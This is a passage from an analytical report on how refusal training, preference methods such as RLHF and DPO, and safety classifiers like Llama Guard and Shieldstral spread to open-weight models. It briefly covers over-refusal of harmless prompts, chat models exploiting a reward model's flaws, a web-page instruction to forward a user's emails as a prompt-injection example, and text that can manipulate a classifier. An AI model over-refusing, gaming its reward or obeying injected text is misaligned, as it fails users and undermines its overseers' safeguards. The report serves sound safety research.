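Z.ai's HarmBench score is about the same as OpenAI's 96.2 and slightly above Anthropic's 94.4. If adoption were measured only by refusals of direct requests, Z.ai would be level with the leading closed developers and Mistral would be far behind. The SOSBench grades are much worse for every developer in the table, while Anthropic gets a B+ and OpenAI a B. The combined scores are consistent with a simple average of the two tests, which would put Z.ai at about 30 on SOSBench, less than a third of its HarmBench score.

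As with CAISI's cyber tests, Z.ai's result depends heavily on how the request is put. But the five developers rank in the same order on both tests, so the differences between them are probably real. The table can't give a yes or no for each developer. A pass mark of 50 on HarmBench would count four of the five as having effective refusals, with DeepSeek barely passing, while the same mark on the combined score would count only two.

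Each row also covers a developer rather than a single model, and some of these developers offer closed models too. Dating adoption would require a score for each release. Open weights help here because people can still download old models and run a new test on them. A researcher could send the same prompts to models released from 2023, such as Llama 2-Chat, through 2026 and find the first release in each family that passes.

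Publishing a test's prompts makes it easier for others to repeat the test, but it also makes the results less trustworthy. Later developers may train on the prompts, deliberately or by accident, and their models will then score better. CAISI keeps its prompts private, which avoids this problem but means that nobody else can run the same test.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal that a user sees may come from a filter outside the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents biology tasks and found that most refusals came from filters run by the companies that provided the models. The filters seemed to react broadly to cues in the wording of a request rather than to the biological risk of the task. A tester who sent the same tasks through a company's service and counted refusals might wrongly attribute the filter's refusals to the model's training.

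Running downloaded weights without a filter or a system prompt rules out both as causes of a refusal. If the model still refuses, it must have learned to during training, though its developer may not have set out to teach it.

One way a model can learn to refuse requests is through distillation, in which a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. If the stronger model declined some of the requests, the developer's model learns to decline similar ones, even if the developer collected the answers only to improve coding or reasoning.

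Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai neither confirmed nor denied this, and Turner, writing for the news site Digit, notes that the findings don't establish unauthorised distillation. If it did take place, some of GLM-5.2's refusals could have come from OpenAI's or Anthropic's work, but CAISI's tests would give the same results either way.

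Even a base model can sometimes refuse, because pretraining text comes largely from the web, which now contains many conversations with chatbots. Testing the base model as well as the chat model helps control for this. If the base model refuses 15% of a set of harmful prompts and the chat model refuses 90%, post-training accounts for most of the difference. The tester has to give both models the prompts in a similar format, since a base model may continue a question with more questions. This control is available only when the developer has released the base model, and it can't separate deliberate refusal training from distillation, which also happens after pretraining.

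The style of a refusal sometimes hints at how a model was trained. A model that names another company as its maker while declining has probably learned from that company's answers, or from web pages that quote them. An answer that begins normally and then breaks down into nonsense could mean the model was trained with circuit breakers. But developers can remove another company's name from their training examples, and models produce nonsense for many other reasons. The same polite refusal can also result from either supervised examples or RLHF.

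A low refusal rate leaves just as much uncertainty about how the model was trained. The developer may have skipped refusal training, done it badly, or done it well and then weakened its effect with later training for other purposes. A behavioural test is therefore direct evidence of whether refusals work, but only indirect evidence that the developer applied a version of refusal training, and almost no evidence of whether it followed a particular published method.

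### Proof of training

A developer could in principle prove what training it did. One scheme, which researchers published in 2021 under the name proof of learning, relies on records that the developer makes during training:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. This is a copy of the weights and of the running averages that the optimiser keeps.
2. It also records the examples used between checkpoints, their order, the settings and any random choices.
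3. A verifier picks some of the intervals, starts from the saved checkpoint and repeats the training.
4. If the result is close enough to the next checkpoint, the verifier accepts that interval.

The developer can make the records hard to change afterwards by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one as it goes. The last checkpoint should match the weights that people download.

The verifier can repeat a random sample of the intervals instead of all of them. If a share p of the intervals is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When 5% are false, 60 checks find at least one about 95% of the time.

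For a whole model, this still takes a lot of computation. If Meta had divided the 1.72 million GPU-hours of pretraining for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would take about 103,000 GPU-hours. Storing 1,000 checkpoints would take about 840 terabytes, because a checkpoint with AdamW needs three numbers for each weight, or about 840 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

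Checking only the refusal training would take far less computing, because a verifier could start from the finished base model. The main difficulty would be that the developer has to hand over its training data. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, and few companies would want to give an outsider such a collection. RLHF adds to the work because the model generates new answers during training, and the verifier needs a record of them all, as well as the reward model that scored them.

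Because of rounding, different GPUs can give slightly different results from the same data and settings, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. Attackers have used that tolerance to construct false training records that pass the check, with less work than the claimed training would take. A stricter check would catch more of these forgeries but would also reject some honest developers.

A valid proof would show more than a refusal test can, because the verifier could read the training examples and see whether they taught the model to decline harmful requests, and whether the answers came from people or from another company's model. But a developer that didn't keep the necessary records in 2023 can't recreate them now. For models already released, researchers have to rely on what developers have written about the training method.

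## What technical reports show about refusal training in open models

Developers' reports can show how and when they trained an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, though some cover the subject in a dozen pages and others in a single sentence. Refusal training is an important test of the hypothesis because it came out of safety research and still became common within a few years.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

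Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the procedure that many later developers adapted. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a closed base model, into a set of models called InstructGPT. A developer who wants refusals can apply it in four steps:

1. People write harmful requests and a suitable answer to each. The model learns to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining.
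2. The model writes several answers to each of a new set of requests, and people compare them. If the request is for a scam email, they should prefer a polite refusal to a convincing email.
3. The developer copies the model and replaces its last layer so that it outputs a single number. This copy becomes the reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score preferred answers higher, using the formula −log σ(r₁ − r₂).
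4. The chat model answers more requests and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step can go wrong if the chat model finds strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the chat model gives answer y to request x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability before this step. The reward becomes

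r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points.

The procedure takes far less computation than pretraining. For the largest model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, supervised training and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-3. They used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People ranked four to nine answers at a time, so one ranking could give up to 36 pairs. Most of the difficulty is in hiring people and deciding what they should prefer.

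### DPO and what it removes

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can learn from the same comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of a high reward minus the penalty. The model that best meets this goal gives each answer the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

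where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Two answers to the same request have the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The reward model's formula needs only that difference. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, the loss is

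−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Suppose y_w is a refusal and y_l is a scam email. Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal 100 times as likely and the email a hundredth as likely, the loss falls to 0.34 with β at 0.1. Changes of that size are normal because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Training pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

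DPO makes the software much simpler than PPO does. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) says that PPO for Alibaba's first Qwen models used four models: the chat model, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a "value model" that helps steady training. DPO needs only the chat model and the reference copy, and the chat model doesn't have to write new answers during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this also makes training more stable.

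DPO trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and its formula is the same whatever the responses are about. In one pair, the preferred response might be a refusal and the other a scam email. Another pair might contain a good summary and a bad one. A developer's statement that it used DPO is therefore not evidence of refusal training unless the developer also describes the data.

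Rafailov and colleagues mostly tested usefulness. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and the PPO model's 57% of the time. For dialogue, they trained on 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, some of which concern harmful requests, but they had GPT-4 judge how helpful the answers were. The largest model in these tests had 6 billion parameters.

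### Two possible starting dates in 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022, about 16 months before Meta released Llama 2-Chat. That lag is a fair estimate for RLHF as a general method but a poor one for refusals, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and let the model comply with harmful requests. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their techniques could also teach a model to refuse, and planned to try this later.

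Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) is a better starting point. The researchers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, people tried to get the model to help with a crime such as bank robbery and picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn. The other answer then served as the better example.

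Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A preference model trained only on data for one did much worse than chance on the other because, for example, the most helpful reply to a would-be bank robber is also the most harmful. A preference model trained on both kinds of data could favour helpful answers in most cases and polite refusals of harmful requests. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, the assistant trained on both was significantly less harmful than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

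The lag before Llama 2-Chat shortens to about 15 months when counted from this paper. Even that may overstate the lag, because Anthropic released only the helpfulness data with the paper and said the harmlessness data would follow. Until that data came out, other developers could read about the method but would have had to collect their own harmful conversations to use it.

### Llama 2-Chat's safety training in detail

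Meta's safety guidelines covered illegal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. Annotators wrote requests in these categories and disguised some of them with role play, false premises or misspellings. The model was supposed to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and then add useful information if it could, rather than just refuse.

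Touvron and colleagues report that 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. In 47% both answers were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The team excluded any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because Anthropic had found that the two can conflict, and a single model might struggle to score both. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if it had marked the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. At the 0.15 cut-off, 89% of the answers that the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers.

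The team also measured whether safety data made the model less helpful. It trained six versions of the model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. More safety data greatly improved safety scores and left the average helpfulness score unchanged. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

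More safety data also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Even with all the safety data, the rate of such refusals was only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts. It was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Such refusals are one reason a developer might use less refusal training than it could.

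More than 350 people tested the models with adversarial prompts before release. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that got a violating answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. On ToxiGen, an automatic test for toxic text, 24.60% of the largest base model's answers were toxic, compared with 0.01% of the chat model's.

Meta's raters also found few violations in Falcon's answers. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers, typically only one or two sentences, which left less room for unsafe content but also made them less helpful. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore weak evidence of refusal training, whereas Meta's account of its data and methods leaves little doubt that Llama 2-Chat was trained to refuse.

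### Open-weight chat models around Llama 2

At least one open-weight model had some refusal training before Llama 2-Chat. Stability AI released StableVicuna on 28 April 2023, about a year after Anthropic's paper, and wrote in the model card that it had used RLHF with a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A week later, MosaicML released MPT-7B-Instruct, which it had trained on some of the same Anthropic data using supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF.

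These models are weaker evidence than Llama 2-Chat. Their developers named the datasets but said little about how much of the data concerned harmful requests or whether the models refused such requests after training. StableVicuna was also fine-tuned from Vicuna, which was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so some of its refusals may have come from ChatGPT.

Vicuna was a version of Meta's first LLaMA, so StableVicuna came out only about two months after its base model. Part of the year's delay may have been spent waiting for a base model good enough to make a chatbot people wanted to use.

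Some developers released chat models without refusal training. Mistral released Mistral 7B Instruct in September 2023, two months after Llama 2. Its model card describes the model as a quick demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune, and states that it has no moderation mechanisms. Mistral suggested a system prompt to make the model more careful, but users could leave it out.

Outsiders couldn't easily tell how Mistral had trained the model. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) includes it in two tables of test results. One table has a dash for the training method, and the other lists supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. A dataset built from secondary sources like this one could easily contain errors.

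Alibaba's Qwen chat models, also from September 2023, are harder to classify. The *Qwen Technical Report* has one sentence on safety data for fine-tuning, which mentions violence, bias and pornography. Alibaba then applied RLHF, but the comparisons it describes for testing its reward model cover helpfulness, summaries and similar subjects, not harmlessness. Alibaba's human evaluation used 300 Chinese instructions on topics such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. The report also gives exact PPO settings and explains why Alibaba chose RoPE, RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

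It is also unclear whether Alibaba released the versions with RLHF. The report distinguishes Qwen-Chat from an improved version called Qwen-Chat-RLHF, and its release statement mentions only Qwen-Chat. The safest conclusion is that the released models had some supervised safety training, but its extent and effect are unknown.

Safety training was optional for open-weight developers in late 2023. Meta and Alibaba used it in leading models, but Mistral left it out and still had one of the most popular small models of the year.

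### Where developers used DPO

Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B in October 2023, about five months after the DPO preprint. Hugging Face had no part in inventing DPO, so this is a case of outside adoption. Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model and first trained it on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, four models had written answers and GPT-4 had rated them for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen answer from the other three became the rejected one.

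A Zephyr training run usually took two to four hours on 16 GPUs and needed no human annotators. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers to everyday and technical questions from 1 to 10. Llama 2-Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained on more than a million human comparisons, scored 6.86.

Zephyr's developers didn't use DPO for safety. They write that the work "does not consider safety considerations" such as harmful outputs or illegal advice. They left these for later because suitable training data would be harder to produce. They also filtered the GPT-3.5 conversations they trained on to favour helpful answers, which may have removed some refusals the model would otherwise have learned.

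The choice of test probably mattered too. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the team's other chat benchmark, mostly reward helpful answers. A month of work on refusals would not have raised the score on either, and might have lowered it if the model became too cautious.

Mistral, the next well-known adopter of DPO, used it with supervised fine-tuning for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct in December 2023. The stated aim was to make the model follow instructions carefully. In its announcement, Mistral warned that the model would follow any instructions it received unless prompted otherwise. It also noted that preference training could be used to ban some outputs, so it evidently knew that DPO could teach refusals and chose to use it for something else.

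Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in April 2024, is probably the first well-known open-weight model that clearly used direct preference optimization (DPO) for safety. In the model card, Microsoft says it used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to improve both instruction following and safety. Meta went further in its July 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, which describes adding both adversarial requests and harmless requests that resembled them to the comparisons used for DPO.

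DPO took about five months to reach an open-weight model as a way to make it more useful, and about eleven as a way to make it safer. This comparison is better than most because both uses involve the same formula, software and amount of computing. But it covers only one technique, and a less famous model may have used DPO for safety before Phi-3-mini did. The gap also doesn't show that safety training itself was delayed, because Meta had already taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse with PPO and related methods and had no urgent need for DPO.

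### Newer methods and reports since 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. The company said it used two newer safety methods in post-training: deliberative alignment and the instruction hierarchy.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The developer puts the relevant part of the policy in the prompt and collects the model's reasoning and answers. A second model, also given the policy, selects the good examples. The first model then trains on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to learn the policy's contents. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, another model with access to the policy judges the answers. Removing the policy before training resembles the context distillation that Meta used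 for Llama 2-Chat, but in deliberative alignment the model learns the reasoning as well as the final answer.

The instruction hierarchy, from April 2024, teaches a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. The system prompt has priority over the user, and the user has priority over text from web pages or tools. For example, the model should ignore an instruction on a web page to forward the user's emails.

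This ranking is less useful against misuse in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can write the system prompt. It can still help a business that runs the model for customers. OpenAI reported that the gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini, one of its closed models, on its tests of this behaviour.

Deliberative alignment took between seven and eight months to reach gpt-oss, and the instruction hierarchy took nearly sixteen. OpenAI developed both methods and the model, so these lags mainly reflect when the company chose to release an open-weight model.

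Other reports from this period vary widely in how much detail they give about safety post-training. Google said it used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to steer its Gemma models away from harmful behaviour. Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a more automated process, in which one model rewrites harmful requests as stories or academic questions, Kimi answers them, and a third model judges the result.

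The best evidence on refusal training comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the post-training data for its OLMo 2 models. It built on a set of about 940,000 prompts from its Tülu 3 project, more than 100,000 of which concern safety or requests that a model should decline. Anyone can read these examples and see what the model learned from them. Developers rarely publish such data, but doing so would resolve most of the uncertainty about Qwen and Mistral.

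Developers may also describe safety training without showing whether it worked. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three developers had disclosed about safety tests by July 2025. Meta reported that it had assessed its Llama models for risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not its methods or results. Alibaba had published a brief test for Qwen2.5, in which the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography or private information. DeepSeek hadn't reported any safety evaluations.

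DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model, describes safety training in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards harmless answers as well as helpful ones. It also reports that R1 scored worse on a Chinese test of factual knowledge after this stage because it declined to answer some of the questions. The paper included no safety test results, so a study that looked only for those would have missed the training, and the description alone doesn't show how well the training worked. DeepSeek added safety tests when the paper appeared in *Nature* that September.

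Reports haven't become steadily more informative since then, as Z.ai's silence about how it trained GLM-5.2 in 2026 shows.

### The lags side by side

The table uses the earliest suitable, well-documented open-weight model, so a more obscure model could shorten some of the lags. Refusal training took 12 to 15 months, longer than the 363 days FlashAttention took to reach Falcon-40B but shorter than the 22 months RoPE took to reach LLaMA. The hypothesis predicts a lag of years for safety techniques, but refusal training took about as long as some successful capability techniques. However, RLHF also makes a model more helpful, so developers had a commercial reason to build most of what refusal training needs.

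| Technique | Published | Open-weight adopter | Lag | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF as in InstructGPT | March 2022 | Llama 2-Chat (July 2023) | about 16 months | Good for RLHF, but the original method didn't teach refusals |
| RLHF with harmlessness comparisons | April 2022 | StableVicuna (April 2023) | about 12 months | Fair: the developer named the data but gave few details |
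| The same | April 2022 | Llama 2-Chat (July 2023) | about 15 months | Strong: detailed account of data, methods and results |
| DPO, for usefulness | May 2023 | Zephyr-7B (October 2023) | about 5 months | Strong: outside adopter, with public code and data |
| DPO, for safety | May 2023 | Phi-3-mini (April 2024) | about 11 months | Fair: clear statement of purpose, possible earlier cases |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | gpt-oss (August 2025) | nearly 16 months | Clear statement, but the same company developed both |
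| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | gpt-oss (August 2025) | 7 to 8 months | Clear statement, but the same company developed both |

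## Safety classifiers released alongside open models

A safety classifier is much easier to date than refusal training because it is a separate model with its own name, files and release date. But it protects nobody until whoever runs the main model turns it on, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they have.

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

A classifier works from a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of content it should flag. Llama Guard's taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. The classifier's prompt contains this list, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe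 and the answer unsafe, under criminal planning.

The label comes with a score. Llama Guard's score is the probability that its first word is "unsafe". Mistral's classifier, which *Shieldstral* (2026) describes, instead answers a yes/no question that the operator writes, such as whether a message promotes violence. It computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the score is

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

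If z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is 0.4, the score is 0.69. The operator's software then blocks any message that scores above a chosen threshold.

Suppose three harmful messages score 0.95, 0.69 and 0.35, and five harmless ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

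No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, so the operator has to choose between missing some harm and blocking some innocent users.

False alarms matter more when harmful messages are rare. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86.4% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test, and 88.0% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Nearly half the prompts in Meta's dataset were unsafe, so these figures imply that it also flagged about 11% of the safe ones. If only 100 of a service's 10,000 messages were harmful, a classifier with the same rates would block 86 harmful messages and about 1,090 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, because Meta took its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where even the safe ones are likely to be borderline.

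Alibaba's classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels messages safe, unsafe or controversial. Operators can treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Alibaba found the controversial cases by training pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and looking for messages that the two models in a pair labeled differently.

Which mode does better depends on the test. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harm caught with the share of flags that are correct. On one set of English prompts, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's published average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each of the seven tests. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard.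 An operator who doesn't know in advance which mode suits its users should expect a score closer to 86 than to 90.

The choice of threshold can also change a classifier's published score. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google reported an F1 of 69.4 for its 9-billion-parameter classifier on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, using the threshold that gave the best result. Mistral later tested the same classifier at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and got 62.4, according to the model card for its *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*.

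### Who published a classifier, and when

Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) dates Llama Guard's release to 7 December 2023. The table counts from that day.

| Classifier | Developer | Built on | Date | Time after Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis classifiers | NVIDIA | Llama Guard and an NVIDIA model | April 2024 (paper) | about 4 months |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | July 2024 (paper) | 7 to 8 months |
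| Granite Guardian | IBM | Granite 3.0 | December 2024 (paper) | about 12 months |
| NemoGuard content safety | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 16 January 2025 | 13 months |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | October 2025 (paper) | about 22 months |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 29 October 2025 | nearly 23 months |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Ministral 3 | 4 August 2026 | nearly 32 months |

Where the table gives a paper's date, the developer may have posted the weights at a slightly different time.

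NVIDIA was quick partly because it started from Meta's work. *AEGIS* (2024) describes how NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama Guard further on its own data and made two versions, a defensive one that treats borderline messages as unsafe and a permissive one that treats them as safe. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that NVIDIA had launched three microservices, which are packaged programs that companies can add to their own systems. They cover content safety, jailbreaks and keeping a chatbot on topic. NVIDIA trained the content-safety one on its Aegis data.

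Later developers extended what safety classifiers could do. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) added checks for answers that the source documents don't support. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, and one version checks an answer token by token as the main model generates it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that reads the operator's written policy and reasons about it before classifying a message. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets still do better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

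Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the longest delays. Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 examples, a number it chose to match Meta's Llama Guard, and reported better results. Mistral used about 54.1 million examples for Shieldstral, which also handles images, but it could have published something simpler much sooner. By the time Shieldstral came out, Mistral's unmoderated 7B Instruct model was almost three years old. OpenAI released a classifier based on gpt-oss only 85 days after gpt-oss itself, though it already had years of experience with a closed moderation service.

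The range of four to nearly 32 months is close to that of latent attention, which outside developers took between four and nearly 28 months to adopt. By publication date alone, safety classifiers spread about as fast as a successful capability technique. However, this comparison overstates how quickly classifiers were adopted, because publishing one doesn't mean that anyone runs it.

### An older idea than Llama Guard

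Llama Guard is a sensible starting point for classifiers that use a fine-tuned language model to read a policy and return a verdict. *Opir* (2026), which introduces another classifier, credits Llama Guard with pioneering this design. Llama Guard's developers, Inan and colleagues, also believed they were the first to treat users' prompts and models' answers as separate classification tasks.

Filtering text with a classifier is much older. Google's Perspective API, a hosted service for spotting toxic comments, dates from 2017. Inan and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Dinan and colleagues on detecting offensive language in conversations with chatbots. Counting from that paper, the technique took about four years to reach Llama Guard and about seven to reach Shieldstral, which would fit the hypothesis that safety techniques take years to enter open-weight models.

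The older services were poor substitutes for an open classifier because operators had to send their messages to another company and accept its fixed policy. In Meta's test, OpenAI's moderation service caught only 25.0% of the unsafe prompts at a threshold of 0.5, but Meta had labelled that test using Llama Guard's own categories. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's service scored 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.847, on a measure that covers all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard's score rose to 0.872 when its prompt included a few examples for each category. Its accuracy was therefore less of an advantage than the fact that operators could run and adapt it themselves, so December 2023 is the better date for the arrival of open-weight classifiers.

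### Publishing, recommending and running

A developer may publish a safety classifier, recommend using one with its model, or run one in a real service, and these are easy to confuse. Anyone can find a published classifier, and recommendations appear in model cards and guides. But most classifiers run on an operator's own servers, which outsiders can't inspect.

The guide that came with Llama 2 in July 2023 advised developers to filter all inputs and outputs, but Meta had no classifier to offer until it released Llama Guard 142 days later. A study that dated adoption from the recommendation would therefore give Llama Guard a negative lag. IBM recommends Granite Guardian for use with any language model, so the classifier's release isn't tied to one main model.

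Some developers keep encouraging people to use their safety classifiers after release. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) offered ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, so operators wouldn't have to write their own. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted people to use the classifier, but it doesn't show how many did.

Download counts come closer to measuring use. A day after Shieldstral's release, its Hugging Face page showed 166 downloads in the past month, while gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million a month. One day is far too short for a fair comparison. Even over a longer period, download counts can misrepresent use, because a bank might download a classifier once and check millions of messages with it, while a researcher's automated tests might download it a hundred times without protecting any users. The counts also don't show which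 main model, if any, the classifier was protecting.

Hosting companies' documents show which safety classifiers operators can easily switch on. According to Shieldstral's page, none of the companies offering hosted models through Hugging Face was running it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says Mistral doesn't offer it as a service either, so operators have to run it themselves. DataRobot, which hosts AI models for businesses, supports NVIDIA's NemoGuard classifiers, but only for customers with premium features enabled. These sources don't show how many operators took the extra steps.

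NVIDIA lists Amdocs, Cerence AI and the retailer Lowe's as users of NeMo Guardrails, its software for connecting safety checks to a model. The list doesn't establish that any of them runs the content-safety classifier, because an operator can use the software without it to keep a chatbot on topic.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and another classifier, WildGuard, "widely adopted", and *UniGuard* (2026) calls Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard "widely used", but neither paper gives figures. *UniGuard* compares a new classifier with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which is evidence that those two are popular in research. A survey of which classifiers operators run, and with which models, would be much more useful, but there doesn't seem to be a public one.

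The clearest documented case of running a classifier is in NVIDIA's own software for its video models. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a pipeline that sends each prompt through the defensive version of Aegis. If Aegis flags the prompt, the user gets an error message and no video. People who use the pipeline as supplied get this protection by default. The paper appeared 13 months after Llama Guard, whose weights Aegis builds on, though NVIDIA was adopting its own version. The case shows only how the supplied software works, and someone running the video models with different code could skip the check.

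Running a classifier takes extra memory and time, which may put some operators off. Llama Guard is as large as the smallest Llama 2 model, and Shieldstral needs a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA says that running up to five checks in parallel adds about half a second to each response. The same page lists the resulting improvement in policy compliance as 1.4 times in one place and 1.5 times in another, so its figures are best read as rough marketing claims. Checking a complete answer also means either making the user wait or showing text that the classifier may later flag. Alibaba's token-by-token version is meant to solve this problem.

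### Whether a removable filter is worth having

The main objection is that anyone running the weights can leave the classifier out. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to install software that would block the request. Filters that the developer runs on its own service don't help either, because, as The Next Web points out about Z.ai's GLM-5.2, they no longer apply once people run the model on their own hardware. Casper and colleagues accept that filters can be very valuable to release with open-weight models, but exclude them from their review of safeguards because users can choose not to run them.

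The objection is decisive when the operator is the person causing the harm. It is much weaker when the operator is a school or a bank and the harm would come from its users, who can send messages but can't control the server. Such an operator has its own reasons to keep the classifier on, and it may want rules that the main model's developer couldn't have chosen for everyone. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform.

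Because the classifier is separate, these operators can also add it to a model released years earlier, or to one that never had refusal training. Fine-tuning the main model can accidentally weaken its refusals, but it doesn't change the classifier. However, Inan and colleagues warn that text in a conversation might manipulate Llama Guard, and that they fine-tuned it only on English. Mistral cautions that encoded text and very long documents make Shieldstral less reliable.

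A developer can also use a classifier during training. Alibaba used Qwen3Guard to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and reported that the model became substantially safer while staying about as helpful. This kind of training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the effect without running a classifier. Unless the developer mentions it, using a classifier this way is as hard to detect from outside as any other kind of refusal training.

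## How circuit breakers, tamper-resistant training and data filtering work, and how well they hold

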